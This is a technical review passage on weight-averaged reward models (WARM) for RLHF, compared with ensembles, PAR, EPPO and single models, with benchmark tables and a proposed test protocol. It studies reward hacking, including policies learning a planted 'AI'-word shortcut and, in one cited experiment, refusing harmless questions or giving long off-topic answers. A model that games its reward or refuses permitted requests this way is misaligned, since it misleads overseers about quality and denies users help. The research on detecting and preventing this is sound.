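The values w₁ to w₇ no longer depend on the token. They start at one seventh each, which gives every routed expert 3.6 percent of the total. Fu and Xue then tune them on 1,000 of the training comparisons, with all other parameters fixed. This tuning probably has little effect because it lasts at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. With an optimizer such as Adam, the values would stay within a few percent of equal.

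The experts are good candidates for averaging because they start as identical copies and share all the surrounding layers. Their timings on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, were:

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.0 hours | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4.0 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Experts before merging | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Experts after merging | 2.0 hours | 382 ms |

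A weight average of four separate models would score as fast as the merged experts but take about twice as long to train.

The merged model performed about as well as an ensemble that averaged the scores of four models. Another language model compared answers from policies trained on each. With m = 6, the merged model's policy won 22.0 percent of comparisons and lost 17.6 percent. With m = 4, it won 11.8 percent and lost 17.1 percent, and the remaining comparisons in both cases were ties. Fu and Xue report that the versions with m = 4 and m = 6 generally scored higher than WARM according to a larger reward model, but they gave WARM only three members.

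The single-model baseline was right on only 44.6 percent of 500 held-out comparisons of helpful answers. That is suspiciously low, since it is worse than guessing, so the merged model's large lead over it means little. The merged model seems to protect less against overoptimization than the unmerged experts do. With m = 6, the larger model's score peaked and then declined when a policy trained on the merged model, but generally kept rising when a policy trained on the unmerged experts. All the reward models tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

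Another option is distillation, which trains one new model to reproduce an ensemble's scores, so the ensemble's members can have any architecture. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used distillation for language models because averages of independently pretrained models performed close to random. With reward models, a developer would score a set of answers once with the ensemble, then train one more model on those scores. That model may not match the ensemble on answers unlike those in the set, so the set should include answers from an optimized policy.

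The gap in computing resources between an ensemble and a weight average is also smaller when the ensemble's members share most of their parameters, as with several output layers on one network or several LoRA adapters on one base model.

### Losing the members' disagreement

An ensemble produces several scores for each answer, and a wide spread is a warning that at least one member is wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two rules that use this information:

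worst case = the lowest of r₁(x, y), …, r_M(x, y)

variance penalty = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose five ensemble members give answer A scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and answer B scores of 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0. B has the higher mean (2.16 to 2.00), but A has the higher worst-case score (1.9 to 1.1) and the higher score under a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 (2.00 to 0.31). A weight average might also score A higher, if averaging weakened whatever feature inflated the fifth member's score for B, but its single score for each answer would not show that the members disagreed.

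These rules need scores with a common zero point. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each member can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. The constants don't affect which answer has the higher mean, but the lowest score might always come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, 0.01 × [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]², which pulls each pair of scores toward a sum of zero.

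Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that a weight average loses information about disagreement among the reward models, but argue that simply averaging the models' scores often works about as well as rules that use this information. They cite *Helping or Herding?*, whose best-of-N results support this claim. The table gives the share of prompts on which the selected answer beat an answer from the SFT model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble had five 3-billion-parameter members and chose among 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies.

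| Rule | Summaries, same pretrained model | Summaries, different pretrained models | Dialogue, same pretrained model | Dialogue, different pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Single model | 85.3% | – | 77.9% | – |

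The mean ranked first in every column. With the smallest models (220 million parameters), the two cautious rules did slightly better than the mean on summaries.

Coste and colleagues found a clearer exception. With clean labels, none of the three rules they tested (the mean, the worst case and a variance penalty) led to overoptimization in best-of-N. With 25 percent of the labels swapped, only the mean did. In reinforcement learning with the swapped labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only about 20 percent under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving toward answers that some members scored too high.

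Differences in setup may explain the conflict. Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500 answers, which gives a KL divergence of 8.4, compared with 3.2 for 64 answers. A larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that one member greatly overrates. Their main reward models also had only 44 million parameters. In Fu and Xue's comparisons, the mean was again the strongest of the three ensemble methods. Their merged model with m = 6 had a net lead of 4.4 points over the mean, 10.2 over the variance penalty and 16.8 over the worst case.

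The reply therefore holds for moderate optimization against reasonably good reward models, but not for small models with noisy labels and heavy optimization. Even in that case, the failure of the mean doesn't prove that a weight average would fail, because the two differ most when labels are noisy. Coste and colleagues published before WARM and didn't test a weight average.

A developer who keeps the members on disk can still monitor their disagreement. Scoring 1 percent of the policy's answers with all five members adds 5 percent to the compute the averaged model uses for scoring. A steadily widening spread in the members' scores would be a reason to stop training or collect new labels, although it can't reveal an error that all the members share.

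### Losing different architectures and pretrained models

The table also shows the value of ensemble members with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version into five reward models. When two 3-billion-parameter reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26 percent if they didn't.

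An ensemble that averaged the scores of five reward models from one pretrained model beat a single reward model by 2.0 points on summaries and 2.6 points on dialogue. With five models that had different pretraining, the gains were 4.7 and 3.7 points. Weight averaging needs models that share pretraining, so a weight average that matched its ensemble would get only the smaller gains. It would give up more than half of the larger gain on summaries and about 30 percent on dialogue.

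Few developers can pretrain five models, but many can fine-tune several public ones. As a compromise, they can average the members that share a base model and run the resulting averages as a small ensemble. Ten members of 7 billion parameters, five on each of two base models, would take up 140 GB as a full ensemble and 28 GB as two averages. The developer would need to put the two averages' scores on the same scale before combining them.

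## How much overoptimization a weight average removes

In the WARM experiments, policies trained against a weight average still collapsed, but they did so later and reached a higher control reward than policies trained against a single reward model. Other groups later found that averaging helps, though the amount varies widely. They also found that changes to training with a single reward model can help as much or more while using less compute. None of these tests compares an average of more than two reward models with an ensemble of the same models.

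### Picking the best of up to 1,000 summaries

Ramé and colleagues first tested best-of-N sampling. One SFT policy, from the PaLM family, wrote eight summaries of each of 15,000 posts, and another, built on T5, wrote 1,000 summaries of each of 1,000 posts. To choose among the summaries, they compared the two most accurate single reward models, a two-member ensemble, and weight averages of two and six members. They repeated the test with reward models trained on data in which 25 percent of the labels were swapped.

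The six-member average did best each time. The table shows its largest gain in control reward over the top-ranked single model, as read from the published plots.

| Source of summaries | Clean labels | 25% of labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, up to 8 per post | about 0.14 | about 0.25 |
| T5, up to 1,000 per post | about 0.35 | about 0.6 |

The gains from averaging are small compared with the gain from best-of-N. With clean labels and T5 summaries, the control reward rose from roughly 3 for a random summary to roughly 7 for the best of 1,000, and averaging accounted for less than a tenth of that gain. With swapped labels, the control reward reached about 6.5, and averaging accounted for about a sixth of the gain. The larger share with swapped labels fits the finding that a weight average reproduces fewer wrong labels.

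In the most quoted best-of-N result, summaries selected by the weight average won up to 92.5 percent of comparisons against a random summary from the SFT policy. The large PaLM model that had labeled the training data judged the comparisons. Every selection method comfortably beat a random summary, so most of the 92.5 percent comes from choosing among many candidates.

Direct comparisons with the six-member average are more informative about averaging. No other method won more than half of them. The six-member average won up to about 62 percent with clean labels and 70 percent with swapped labels.

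WARM doesn't specify how it counted posts for which both methods picked the same summary. If it left them out, and its models agreed on 43 percent of posts, as those of Eisenstein and colleagues did, a 62 percent win rate on the remaining posts would be 57 percent over all posts, counting each tie as half a win.

The six-member average gained less when the control reward model supplied the training labels: at most about 0.13 points on T5 summaries, compared with 0.35 when the large PaLM model supplied them. Ramé and colleagues observed that changing the labels also changed how much the members differed, which may explain the smaller gain. There may also have been less noise for averaging to remove, because the control model gives each summary one score, so its labels never contradict one another, while separate judgments of pairs can.

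The AI labeler's preference for the summaries chosen by the six-member average kept increasing as N rose to 1,000. The best-of-N tests therefore show that a weight average selects better summaries, but not whether averaging delays a fall in quality, because they ended before any fall began.

### Training a policy until it collapses

The reinforcement learning runs did go far enough. Ramé and colleagues trained the policy, a PaLM-XS model one size larger than the reward models, with a version of REINFORCE. This algorithm makes an answer more likely when its reward exceeds a predicted baseline and less likely when its reward falls below it. They tracked the control reward against training steps and against KL divergence from the SFT model.

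One experiment, with clean labels and a KL coefficient of 0.003, compared weight averages of two, six and ten members with a two-member ensemble and two single models. Averaging six members instead of two raised the control reward at a given KL divergence, while averaging ten instead of six only delayed its collapse. With the two-member ensemble, the control reward started to collapse early and peaked much lower than with even the two-member weight average.

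They also ran the six-member average and the single models with a weaker and a stronger KL penalty. The approximate figures below come from the plots and cover all the reward models in each set of runs.

| Labels | KL coefficient | Highest control reward | Largest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.001 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Clean | 0.003 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 0.01 | 10 | 700 |
| 25% swapped | 0.01 | 7 | 175 |

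The penalty slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With the penalty at 0.001, the control reward in the worst run fell below −7. At 0.01, the runs lasted about 17,500 steps, roughly twice as long as the others, but the control reward in the worst run ended near 2. A random summary from the SFT policies in the best-of-N tests scored about 3 or 4, so the optimized policy ended up worse than the model it started from.

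Averaging also didn't make up for bad labels. With the KL coefficient at 0.01, the best control reward was about three points lower with swapped labels than with clean ones, even though both sets of runs included a six-member average. Some of this gap may come from the KL penalty. Random swaps shrink the margins a reward model learns, so the same coefficient holds the policy closer to the SFT model. The policies trained on swapped labels did move much less.

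The advantage over a single model varied during training. Ramé and colleagues compared the policy trained with the six-model average to the policy trained with the best single model, at equal numbers of steps and under all three KL coefficients. The first policy's win rate ranged from about 20 to 80 percent. If the weight average gives smaller scores, its policy could learn more slowly at first and overtake the other policy later, which would produce low win rates early on. The ranking at any one step is therefore weak evidence about either reward model.

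### What the 79.4 percent win rate compares

In WARM's headline result, a policy trained with a weight average of six reward models won 79.4 percent of comparisons against a policy trained with the top-ranked single reward model. The winning policy came from step 3,500 of its run and the losing policy from step 3,000. The first 2,000 steps were a warm-up for the policy, so the winner had trained for 1,500 steps after the warm-up and the loser for 1,000.

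Different stopping points are reasonable, because a developer would stop each run near its own best policy. Step 3,500 was a good choice for the weight average because the policy at that step won 99.8 percent of comparisons with the SFT model, the highest rate of any policy. Ramé and colleagues don't show that step 3,000 was equally good for the single model. If that run peaked at another step, the weight average's true advantage is smaller.

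Win rates against an opponent as weak as the SFT model also do little to distinguish strong policies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 99.8 percent win rate against the SFT model corresponds to a score difference of 6.21, and the 79.4 percent win rate against the single model's policy corresponds to a difference of 1.35. The single model's policy would then lead the SFT model by 4.86, which is a win rate of 99.2 percent. That is only 0.6 percentage points lower, although the single model's policy loses the direct comparison 79 to 21.

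The judge is a more serious weakness because it also labeled the training data. A policy that has picked up the judge's biases looks better than it is, just as a reward model does on the test comparisons. The control reward is only a partial check because it comes from another PaLM model. Ramé and colleagues cite research in which AI labels matched human preferences well, but they didn't have people compare the final policies, whose answers may differ greatly from those in that research.

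The paper reports no repeated runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed, and the timing of a collapse may be especially variable. The higher control reward appeared with both clean and swapped labels and across several KL coefficients, so the direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is much less certain.

### Two members against two

The charts from Ramé and colleagues show six and ten averaged models far above the prediction ensemble, but the ensemble had only two members, which could explain most of the gap. If errors have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for correlated errors gives two members 75 percent of a single model's error variance and six members 58 percent. Six models would therefore beat two even if averaging weights and averaging scores worked equally well.

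The comparison at two members is fair in this respect, and the weight average did better than the ensemble in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. This is somewhat surprising because the two methods were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. Perhaps the weight average suppressed rare, extreme errors that barely affect accuracy. It may also have produced smaller scores, which would make the policy move more slowly at a given KL coefficient. The ensemble had a lower control reward when plotted against KL divergence, which suggests that the scale of the scores isn't the whole explanation. Without repeated runs, though, the result could still be due to chance.

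A developer who can afford a six-member ensemble therefore has no result from this paper that settles the choice.

### Six averaged models and a common opponent

Miao and colleagues tested larger combinations on Llama3-8B, but only against a method of their own. Their method, EPPO, keeps an ordinary reward model and changes the reward. They define the energy of a layer's input or output as the sum of the absolute values in it, and the energy loss as the amount by which the layer reduces this sum. In their experiments, the energy loss in the policy's last layer grew during reinforcement learning and was unusually large in answers that exploited the reward model. EPPO therefore trains on

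reward = r(x, y) − η·|E_SFT − E_policy|

where E_SFT and E_policy are the energy losses in the last layers of the SFT model and the policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty.

They compared EPPO with policies trained on six averaged reward models and on ensembles of five. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won, tied and lost. The last column, computed from the others, gives the opponent's average score, counting a tie as half a win.

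| EPPO's opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR summaries | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight average of six | 56 / 33 / 11 | 57 / 28 / 15 | 53 / 28 / 19 | 43 / 34 / 23 | 32% |
| Ensemble, mean | 64 / 27 / 9 | 66 / 23 / 11 | 57 / 27 / 16 | 52 / 28 / 20 | 27% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 48 / 37 / 15 | 63 / 24 / 13 | 45 / 32 / 23 | 56 / 26 / 18 | 32% |
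| Ensemble, variance penalty | 59 / 31 / 10 | 64 / 24 / 12 | 49 / 30 / 21 | 40 / 36 / 24 | 32% |
| Single model | 76 / 17 / 7 | 78 / 12 / 10 | 68 / 20 / 12 | 66 / 21 / 13 | 19% |
| Single model, KL penalty | 59 / 30 / 11 | 46 / 33 / 21 | 51 / 29 / 20 | 57 / 25 / 18 | 32% |

Against EPPO, the weight average scored 3.5 to 6.5 points higher than the mean ensemble on all four datasets. It did not consistently beat the two cautious ensembles. The worst-case rule did better than the weight average on Anthropic-Helpful and AlpacaFarm and worse on the other two.

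The last row matters most for a developer because a single reward model with a tuned KL penalty scored as well on average as the weight average of six. Miao and colleagues picked the best of five KL coefficients for each task, 0.01 for dialogue and 0.1 for summaries. They list the KL penalty as a separate method, so the averaged and ensembled models apparently ran without one. Both approaches improved on plain training by the same amount on average, but weight averaging required training six reward models instead of one. Combining them might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

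EPPO's opponents were never tested against one another, so all these comparisons between them are indirect. Results against a common opponent can mislead when policies do well on different prompts. Suppose EPPO's answers always have a quality of 2, policy A's have a quality of 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, and policy B's always have a quality of 1. Policy A wins half its comparisons with EPPO and policy B wins none, but A and B each win half their comparisons with each other.

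If a single overall strength described each policy, the Bradley-Terry model could use these results to estimate how the weight average would do directly against the mean ensemble. On Anthropic-Helpful, the weight average scored 27.5 percent against EPPO and the ensemble scored 22.5 percent, so the weight average should score about 57 percent against the ensemble. This is a useful guess at the size of the advantage, but the table can't test the assumption behind it.

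Sampling error makes the individual gaps even less certain. If Anthropic-Helpful contributed 500 prompts, the five-point gap would have a standard error of about two points. Retraining the policies with other seeds could add more variation than the choice of prompts does. Having six members instead of five matters little by comparison, since at a correlation of 0.5 it lowers the remaining error variance from 60 to 58 percent.

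Miao and colleagues also looked directly for remaining reward hacking, using a separate model's internal representation in which exploitative answers tend to appear as outliers. Policies trained on the weight average or the ensembles produced fewer outliers than the policy trained on a single reward model, but some remained under every method. In the dialogue experiments, policies typically hacked the reward by refusing harmless questions or giving long, off-topic answers.

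### A bounded reward on one model

Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a smaller model and a different way of changing the reward. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), scores the policy's answer and a reference answer from the SFT model with the same reward model, then trains on

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r and r_ref are the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's answer beats the reference. They normally average it over ten reference answers, though one was enough for good results.

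Under this formula, the policy gains little by exploiting the reward model. An answer that scores one point above its reference gets a reward of 0.73, and one that scores five points above gets 0.993. If the policy then finds a trick that raises the score to 20 points above the reference, the reward rises by less than 0.01.

The team trained Gemma2-2B policies on about 33,000 general-instruction examples, all with a KL coefficient of 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's answers against those of the SFT model. With an ordinary reward model, the judge's preference for the policy collapsed during training. Using a weight-averaged reward model reduced the drop, but the resulting policy still ended below the one trained with PAR.

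They also tested the policies on two public benchmarks after one pass over the data. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a policy's answers beat the SFT model's, corrected for length. MT-Bench scores answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
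| Single model | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Weight average of five | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Single model, rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Single model, PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Without averaging, the policy lost nearly every comparison with the SFT model, whereas with averaging it won about 61 percent after the length correction and scored slightly higher than the SFT model on MT-Bench. Two methods that only transform the score of a single reward model did even better, with a fifth of the reward model training.

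The table overstates the differences for a developer who stops early. Every policy comes from the end of the run, when training against an ordinary reward model has done the most damage. That policy was presumably better earlier in the run, and a developer who watched the win rate would have stopped then. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, PAR, has a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run and mainly keeps quality high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. Much of the weight average's advantage over the single model may also come from keeping quality high for longer.

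A developer can in principle combine the two approaches by applying the sigmoid to the scores of a weight-averaged model. Fu and colleagues note that PAR can work alongside changes to the reward model, but the comparison tests PAR only with a single reward model. It also doesn't include a prediction ensemble, so it doesn't test whether averaging weights is better than averaging scores.

### What ensembles achieve

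A weight average imitates an ensemble, so it is natural to compare their effects on overoptimization. The results of the two main experiments on ensembles differ widely.

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five small reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They report that best-of-N with an ensemble reached a final gold score up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 percent higher when a quarter of them were wrong. Ensembling also helped with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy.

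Two design choices make these percentages larger than a developer's likely gain. The baseline is the average result of the five single models, while WARM used the top-ranked one. The percentages are also measured at the largest number of answers, where a single model may be past its peak. The best-of-N formula from Gao and colleagues shows how much this second choice can matter. If a = 1 and an ensemble lowers b from 0.25 to 0.20, the gold score at a KL divergence of 8.4 (12,500 answers) rises 53 percent, from 0.80 to 1.22. The peak rises only 25 percent, from 1.00 to 1.25.

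In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles worked best together with a KL penalty. Without one, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With a small KL coefficient of 0.01, both rules prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its policy was clearly worse. The main results are averaged over three reinforcement learning runs, so they are more reliable than results from a single run.

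Eisenstein and colleagues measured smaller gains, using larger reward models and much weaker selection. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gains of 2.0 and 2.6 points reported above for shared pretraining both imply that the mean ensemble's choice would beat a single model's choice in about 54 percent of direct comparisons. Their title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

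The WARM results with clean labels are at the high end of this range. The best-of-N win rate reaches 62 percent, or 57 percent if agreements are counted as ties, compared with the 54 percent implied for an ensemble. The difference could come partly from choosing six members out of ten, using more candidates, and using a judge that also labeled the training data. With clean labels and moderate selection, a developer should expect the win rate to improve by a few points. The large effects appear when labels are noisy or when the policy trains long enough for a single reward model to fail.

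### Running a fair comparison

A fair test needs at least four reward functions built from the same training data: the best single reward model, the same model with a bounded reward such as PAR, the weight average of M members, and the mean ensemble of the same M members. Because the weight average and the ensemble use the same members, any difference between them comes from how the members are combined. Five or six members are enough. If there isn't enough compute to run an ensemble of that size during reinforcement learning, the test can start with best-of-N on stored answers, which takes less compute because every method can score the same answers.

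Before training the policies, the developer should match the spread of the scores, as described earlier, so that one KL coefficient has roughly the same effect on each method. PAR changes the shape of the reward as well as its spread and needs its own coefficient. The comparison then proceeds in five steps:

1. Train several policies on each reward, with the same prompts and number of steps, and save checkpoints at regular intervals.
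2. Measure every checkpoint's KL divergence from the SFT model.
3. Have the judge compare answers from different methods directly, using checkpoints with similar KL divergence.
4. Choose each run's best checkpoint on one set of prompts, then compare these checkpoints on another set.
5. Continue at least one run per method until quality falls, so that the test covers the collapse as well as the peak.

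Step 3 compares the policies at equal KL divergence, which shows which reward gives more quality for the same movement away from the SFT model. Step 4 compares the best checkpoints to find which reward gives the better final policy. It needs a separate set of prompts because the highest of ten measured win rates is partly due to luck.

The judge should be neither the model that labeled the training data nor a closely related model. Presenting each pair in both orders removes most of the preference for whichever answer comes first. A small human check is also feasible. In a later experiment with PAR by Fu and colleagues, two of the paper's authors judged 200 pairs of answers. They agreed with each other on 78 percent of pairs and with the AI judge, GPT-5-nano, almost as often, on about 75 percent. Outside annotators who don't know which method produced each answer would provide a stronger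 check.

The number of prompts determines how small a difference the test can detect. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a 54 percent win rate would be 2.5 standard errors above an even result. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the same win rate could easily be due to chance.

More prompts can't compensate for too few training runs. Suppose the win rate against a fixed opponent has a standard deviation of three points across repeated runs of the same method. With a single run per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 4.2 points from this source alone. Three runs each reduce it to 2.4 points, and ten runs each to 1.3. Some of the repeats should use different reward models as well as different policy seeds, because otherwise the result applies only to one set of members. Ten trained members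 can supply two separate sets of five, which is enough to reveal a large difference between sets.

If the weight average does better than the ensemble at the same training step but the two curves match when plotted against KL divergence, the weight average only slowed the policy down, and a larger KL coefficient would have done the same for the ensemble. If both combinations reach a higher peak than either single-model method and perform similarly, the weight average is the better choice because it takes less compute to run. If a single model with a bounded reward reaches the same peak and holds it as long, there is no reason to train the other members.

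## Errors that every averaged model shares

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM doesn't remove every bias in the preference data. They expect the weight average to judge summaries mainly by length if each member does. A prediction ensemble has the same problem, because no member makes the opposite mistake.

Members are likely to share some errors because they train on the same labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a language model that favored the longer answer reproduced about 57 percent of the human labels in two public datasets. Some of that preference is legitimate, since longer answers often contain more information. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 57 percent is more than 40 standard errors from an even split, so every run will learn the pattern whatever its data order or dropout rate. Weight averaging also requires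 members with the same pretraining, and the paper cites evidence that reward models inherit values from their pretrained models.

When all the members share an error, their scores agree, so neither the spread of those scores nor an interpolation sweep will reveal it. Held-out accuracy won't reveal it either if the test labels have the same bias.

### A shortcut that every run learns

In the simplified network behind WARM's theory, a feature that each run learns with probability p has a weight of p in a large ensemble and p² in a large weight average. A shortcut that every run learns has p = 1, and since 1² = 1, it keeps its full weight while less common features lose some of theirs. Ramé and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their formulas. Take a shortcut with p = 1 and two valid features with p = 0.8 and p = 0.2, all equally strong:

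| | Shortcut | Feature with p = 0.8 | Feature with p = 0.2 | Shortcut's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Weight average of 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Weight average of 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 58% |
| Weight average, no limit | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 60% |

The difference matters when the shortcut favors the worse answer and the two valid features favor the better one. The ensemble scores the two answers equally, since 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00. The weight average of six models scores the worse answer 0.27 points higher. The better answer would win only if the shortcut's strength were below 0.73 in the weight average, or below 1.00 in the ensemble.

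These figures hold only for the simplified network. In the more realistic version for fine-tuned models, squaring affects only a small part of the score, and the shortcut's share would barely rise above 50 percent.

### Better answers that carry a bias

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a shortcut of this kind and tested WARM on it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to produce two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you". The accurate, safe answers kept mentioning "AI", while the unhelpful or harmful ones didn't mention it.

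GPT-4.1 ranked four of this policy's answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training comparison. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.2 percent of the comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 percent. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance, 36.1 percent to 1.3 percent. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the version without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time when given two versions of an answer with similar content.

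A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even when every label is correct, because a comparison records which answer is better but not why. In this data, when only one of the two answers contained "AI", that answer was preferred 99.7 percent of the time. Training on the data therefore encourages every reward model to reward the word. Averaging the models reduces memorization of mislabeled examples, which doesn't help here because the labels are correct.

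Hahm and colleagues then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared WARM with two other methods meant to resist reward hacking. InfoRM trains a reward model to keep only the information about an answer that helps predict the label. RRM adds comparisons in which the losing answer won on a different prompt, so features unrelated to the prompt appear in both winning and losing answers.

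With WARM, the share of answers containing "AI" rose faster than with InfoRM or RRM and reached 100 percent. The other two methods limited this bias, and the share peaked at 59 percent with InfoRM and 67 percent with RRM. However, the policy trained with WARM also improved the most. Its win rate against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-4.1, was above 90 percent, compared with 64 percent for InfoRM and 70 percent for RRM.

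With a single reward model in the same setup, the share also rose from 19.4 to 100 percent. Weight averaging didn't prevent the bias in this experiment, but Hahm and colleagues didn't test a prediction ensemble, so their results don't show whether one would have done better. They also don't say how many models they averaged.

A separate test measured how much the word "AI" itself affected each reward model's scores. For each of 1,000 new prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two versions of an answer with similar content, only one of which contained "AI".

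| Reward model | Pairs in which the "AI" version scored higher | Mean advantage of the "AI" version | Standard deviation of all scores | Highest share of "AI" answers under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.9% | 0.61 | 1.68 | 100% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 0.64 | 0.97 | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.60 | 1.20 | 59% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.27 | 1.75 | 67% |

The word added almost the same number of points in the weight average as in the single model, but the weight average rewarded it much more consistently. If the score differences within pairs are normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.83 for the single model and 0.35 for the weight average. Averaging seems to have removed much of the noise that sometimes hid the bias, but left the bias. The result also fits the feature calculation, in which the shortcut keeps its weight while other features shrink. But an ensemble would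 reduce noise too, and one trained example of each method isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How much of the bias comes from the reward model

The rise to 100 percent overstates the effect of the shortcut, because this policy's good answers nearly always contained "AI". Even a perfect reward model would often have selected answers containing it. Hahm and colleagues showed this with four public reward models that had not been trained on the biased data. In the paired test, these models scored the "AI" version higher in only 13 to 30 percent of pairs. Yet when they selected among the policy's own answers, the share of selected answers containing "AI" still rose with the number of candidates.

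The best-of-N results are weak evidence about WARM. With the single reward model, the share of selected answers containing "AI" rose from 20 percent at N = 1 to 60 percent at N = 16, and WARM, InfoRM and RRM behaved almost identically to one another. WARM scored the policy's own answers 4.74 points higher on average when they contained "AI" than when they didn't. In the paired test, the word alone added 0.64 points, so most of that gap probably reflects quality.

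A better test of the shortcut uses policies whose good answers have no special connection to the word "AI". Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on ordinary conversations, then trained them with PPO against single reward models that had learned from the biased comparisons. By the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of answers containing "AI" had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 percent for one policy and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent for the other. A reward model can therefore pass the bias to a policy that didn't have it, though the effect was much smaller. Hahm and colleagues did not repeat this test with a weight-averaged reward model.

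The effect also appeared with a less extreme bias than in the main experiment. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, best-of-N with 16 candidates still raised their share from 11.0 to 33.2 percent. When the two groups were about equal in quality, the share didn't rise. In another test, Hahm and colleagues mixed biased comparisons into an ordinary dataset, and the effect appeared once the biased comparisons made up 5 percent of the data.

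Hahm and colleagues trained the connection between quality and bias into their policy, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Weaker connections are plausible, though. For example, one language model's answers may be both more accurate and more heavily formatted than another's, and a reward model trained on comparisons between them could learn to reward the formatting.

### Testing for a shared bias

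The paired test is easy to adapt. A developer picks a feature suspected of biasing the reward model, such as length, bullet points, flattery or a confident tone, and has a language model write two versions of the same answer that differ only in that feature. A person should read a sample of the pairs, because adding the feature can also change the answer's quality. The reward model then scores both versions in each pair. As in the length test of Lu and colleagues, a split far from 50–50 in which version scores higher indicates a bias, and 1,000 pairs are enough to detect a moderate one.

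Both the merged model and each of its members should score the pairs. If all the members give the feature a similar advantage, averaging won't remove it. If only one or two do, the advantage should be much smaller in the merged model. The size of the advantage matters as well as the share of pairs that show it, because averaging can make a tiny bias appear in almost every pair. A useful measure of size is the mean advantage divided by the standard deviation of the scores for ordinary answers to the same prompt.

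The paired test shows whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers with a feature, but not how far a policy will exploit this. InfoRM scored the answer with "AI" higher in more pairs than the single model did, yet the policy trained on InfoRM used the word less. The developer should also count how many of the policy's answers contain the feature during training, using the same prompts at each checkpoint. If 19.4 percent of answers to 500 prompts contain it, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a rise to 30 percent would be clear.

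The two checks work best together:

| Paired test | Share of answers with the feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature raises the score | Rising | The policy is exploiting the reward model |
| Feature raises the score | Steady | The policy hasn't found the shortcut yet, or the KL penalty is holding it back |
| No effect, or lowers the score | Rising | The policy's better answers happen to contain the feature |

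In the last case, changing the reward model may not help. The developer needs good answers without the feature, for instance from another model or from rewritten training examples.

Length bias must be measured among answers to the same prompt, because best-of-N only compares those. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose to 0.116. The pooled figure therefore made the correction look far more successful than it was.

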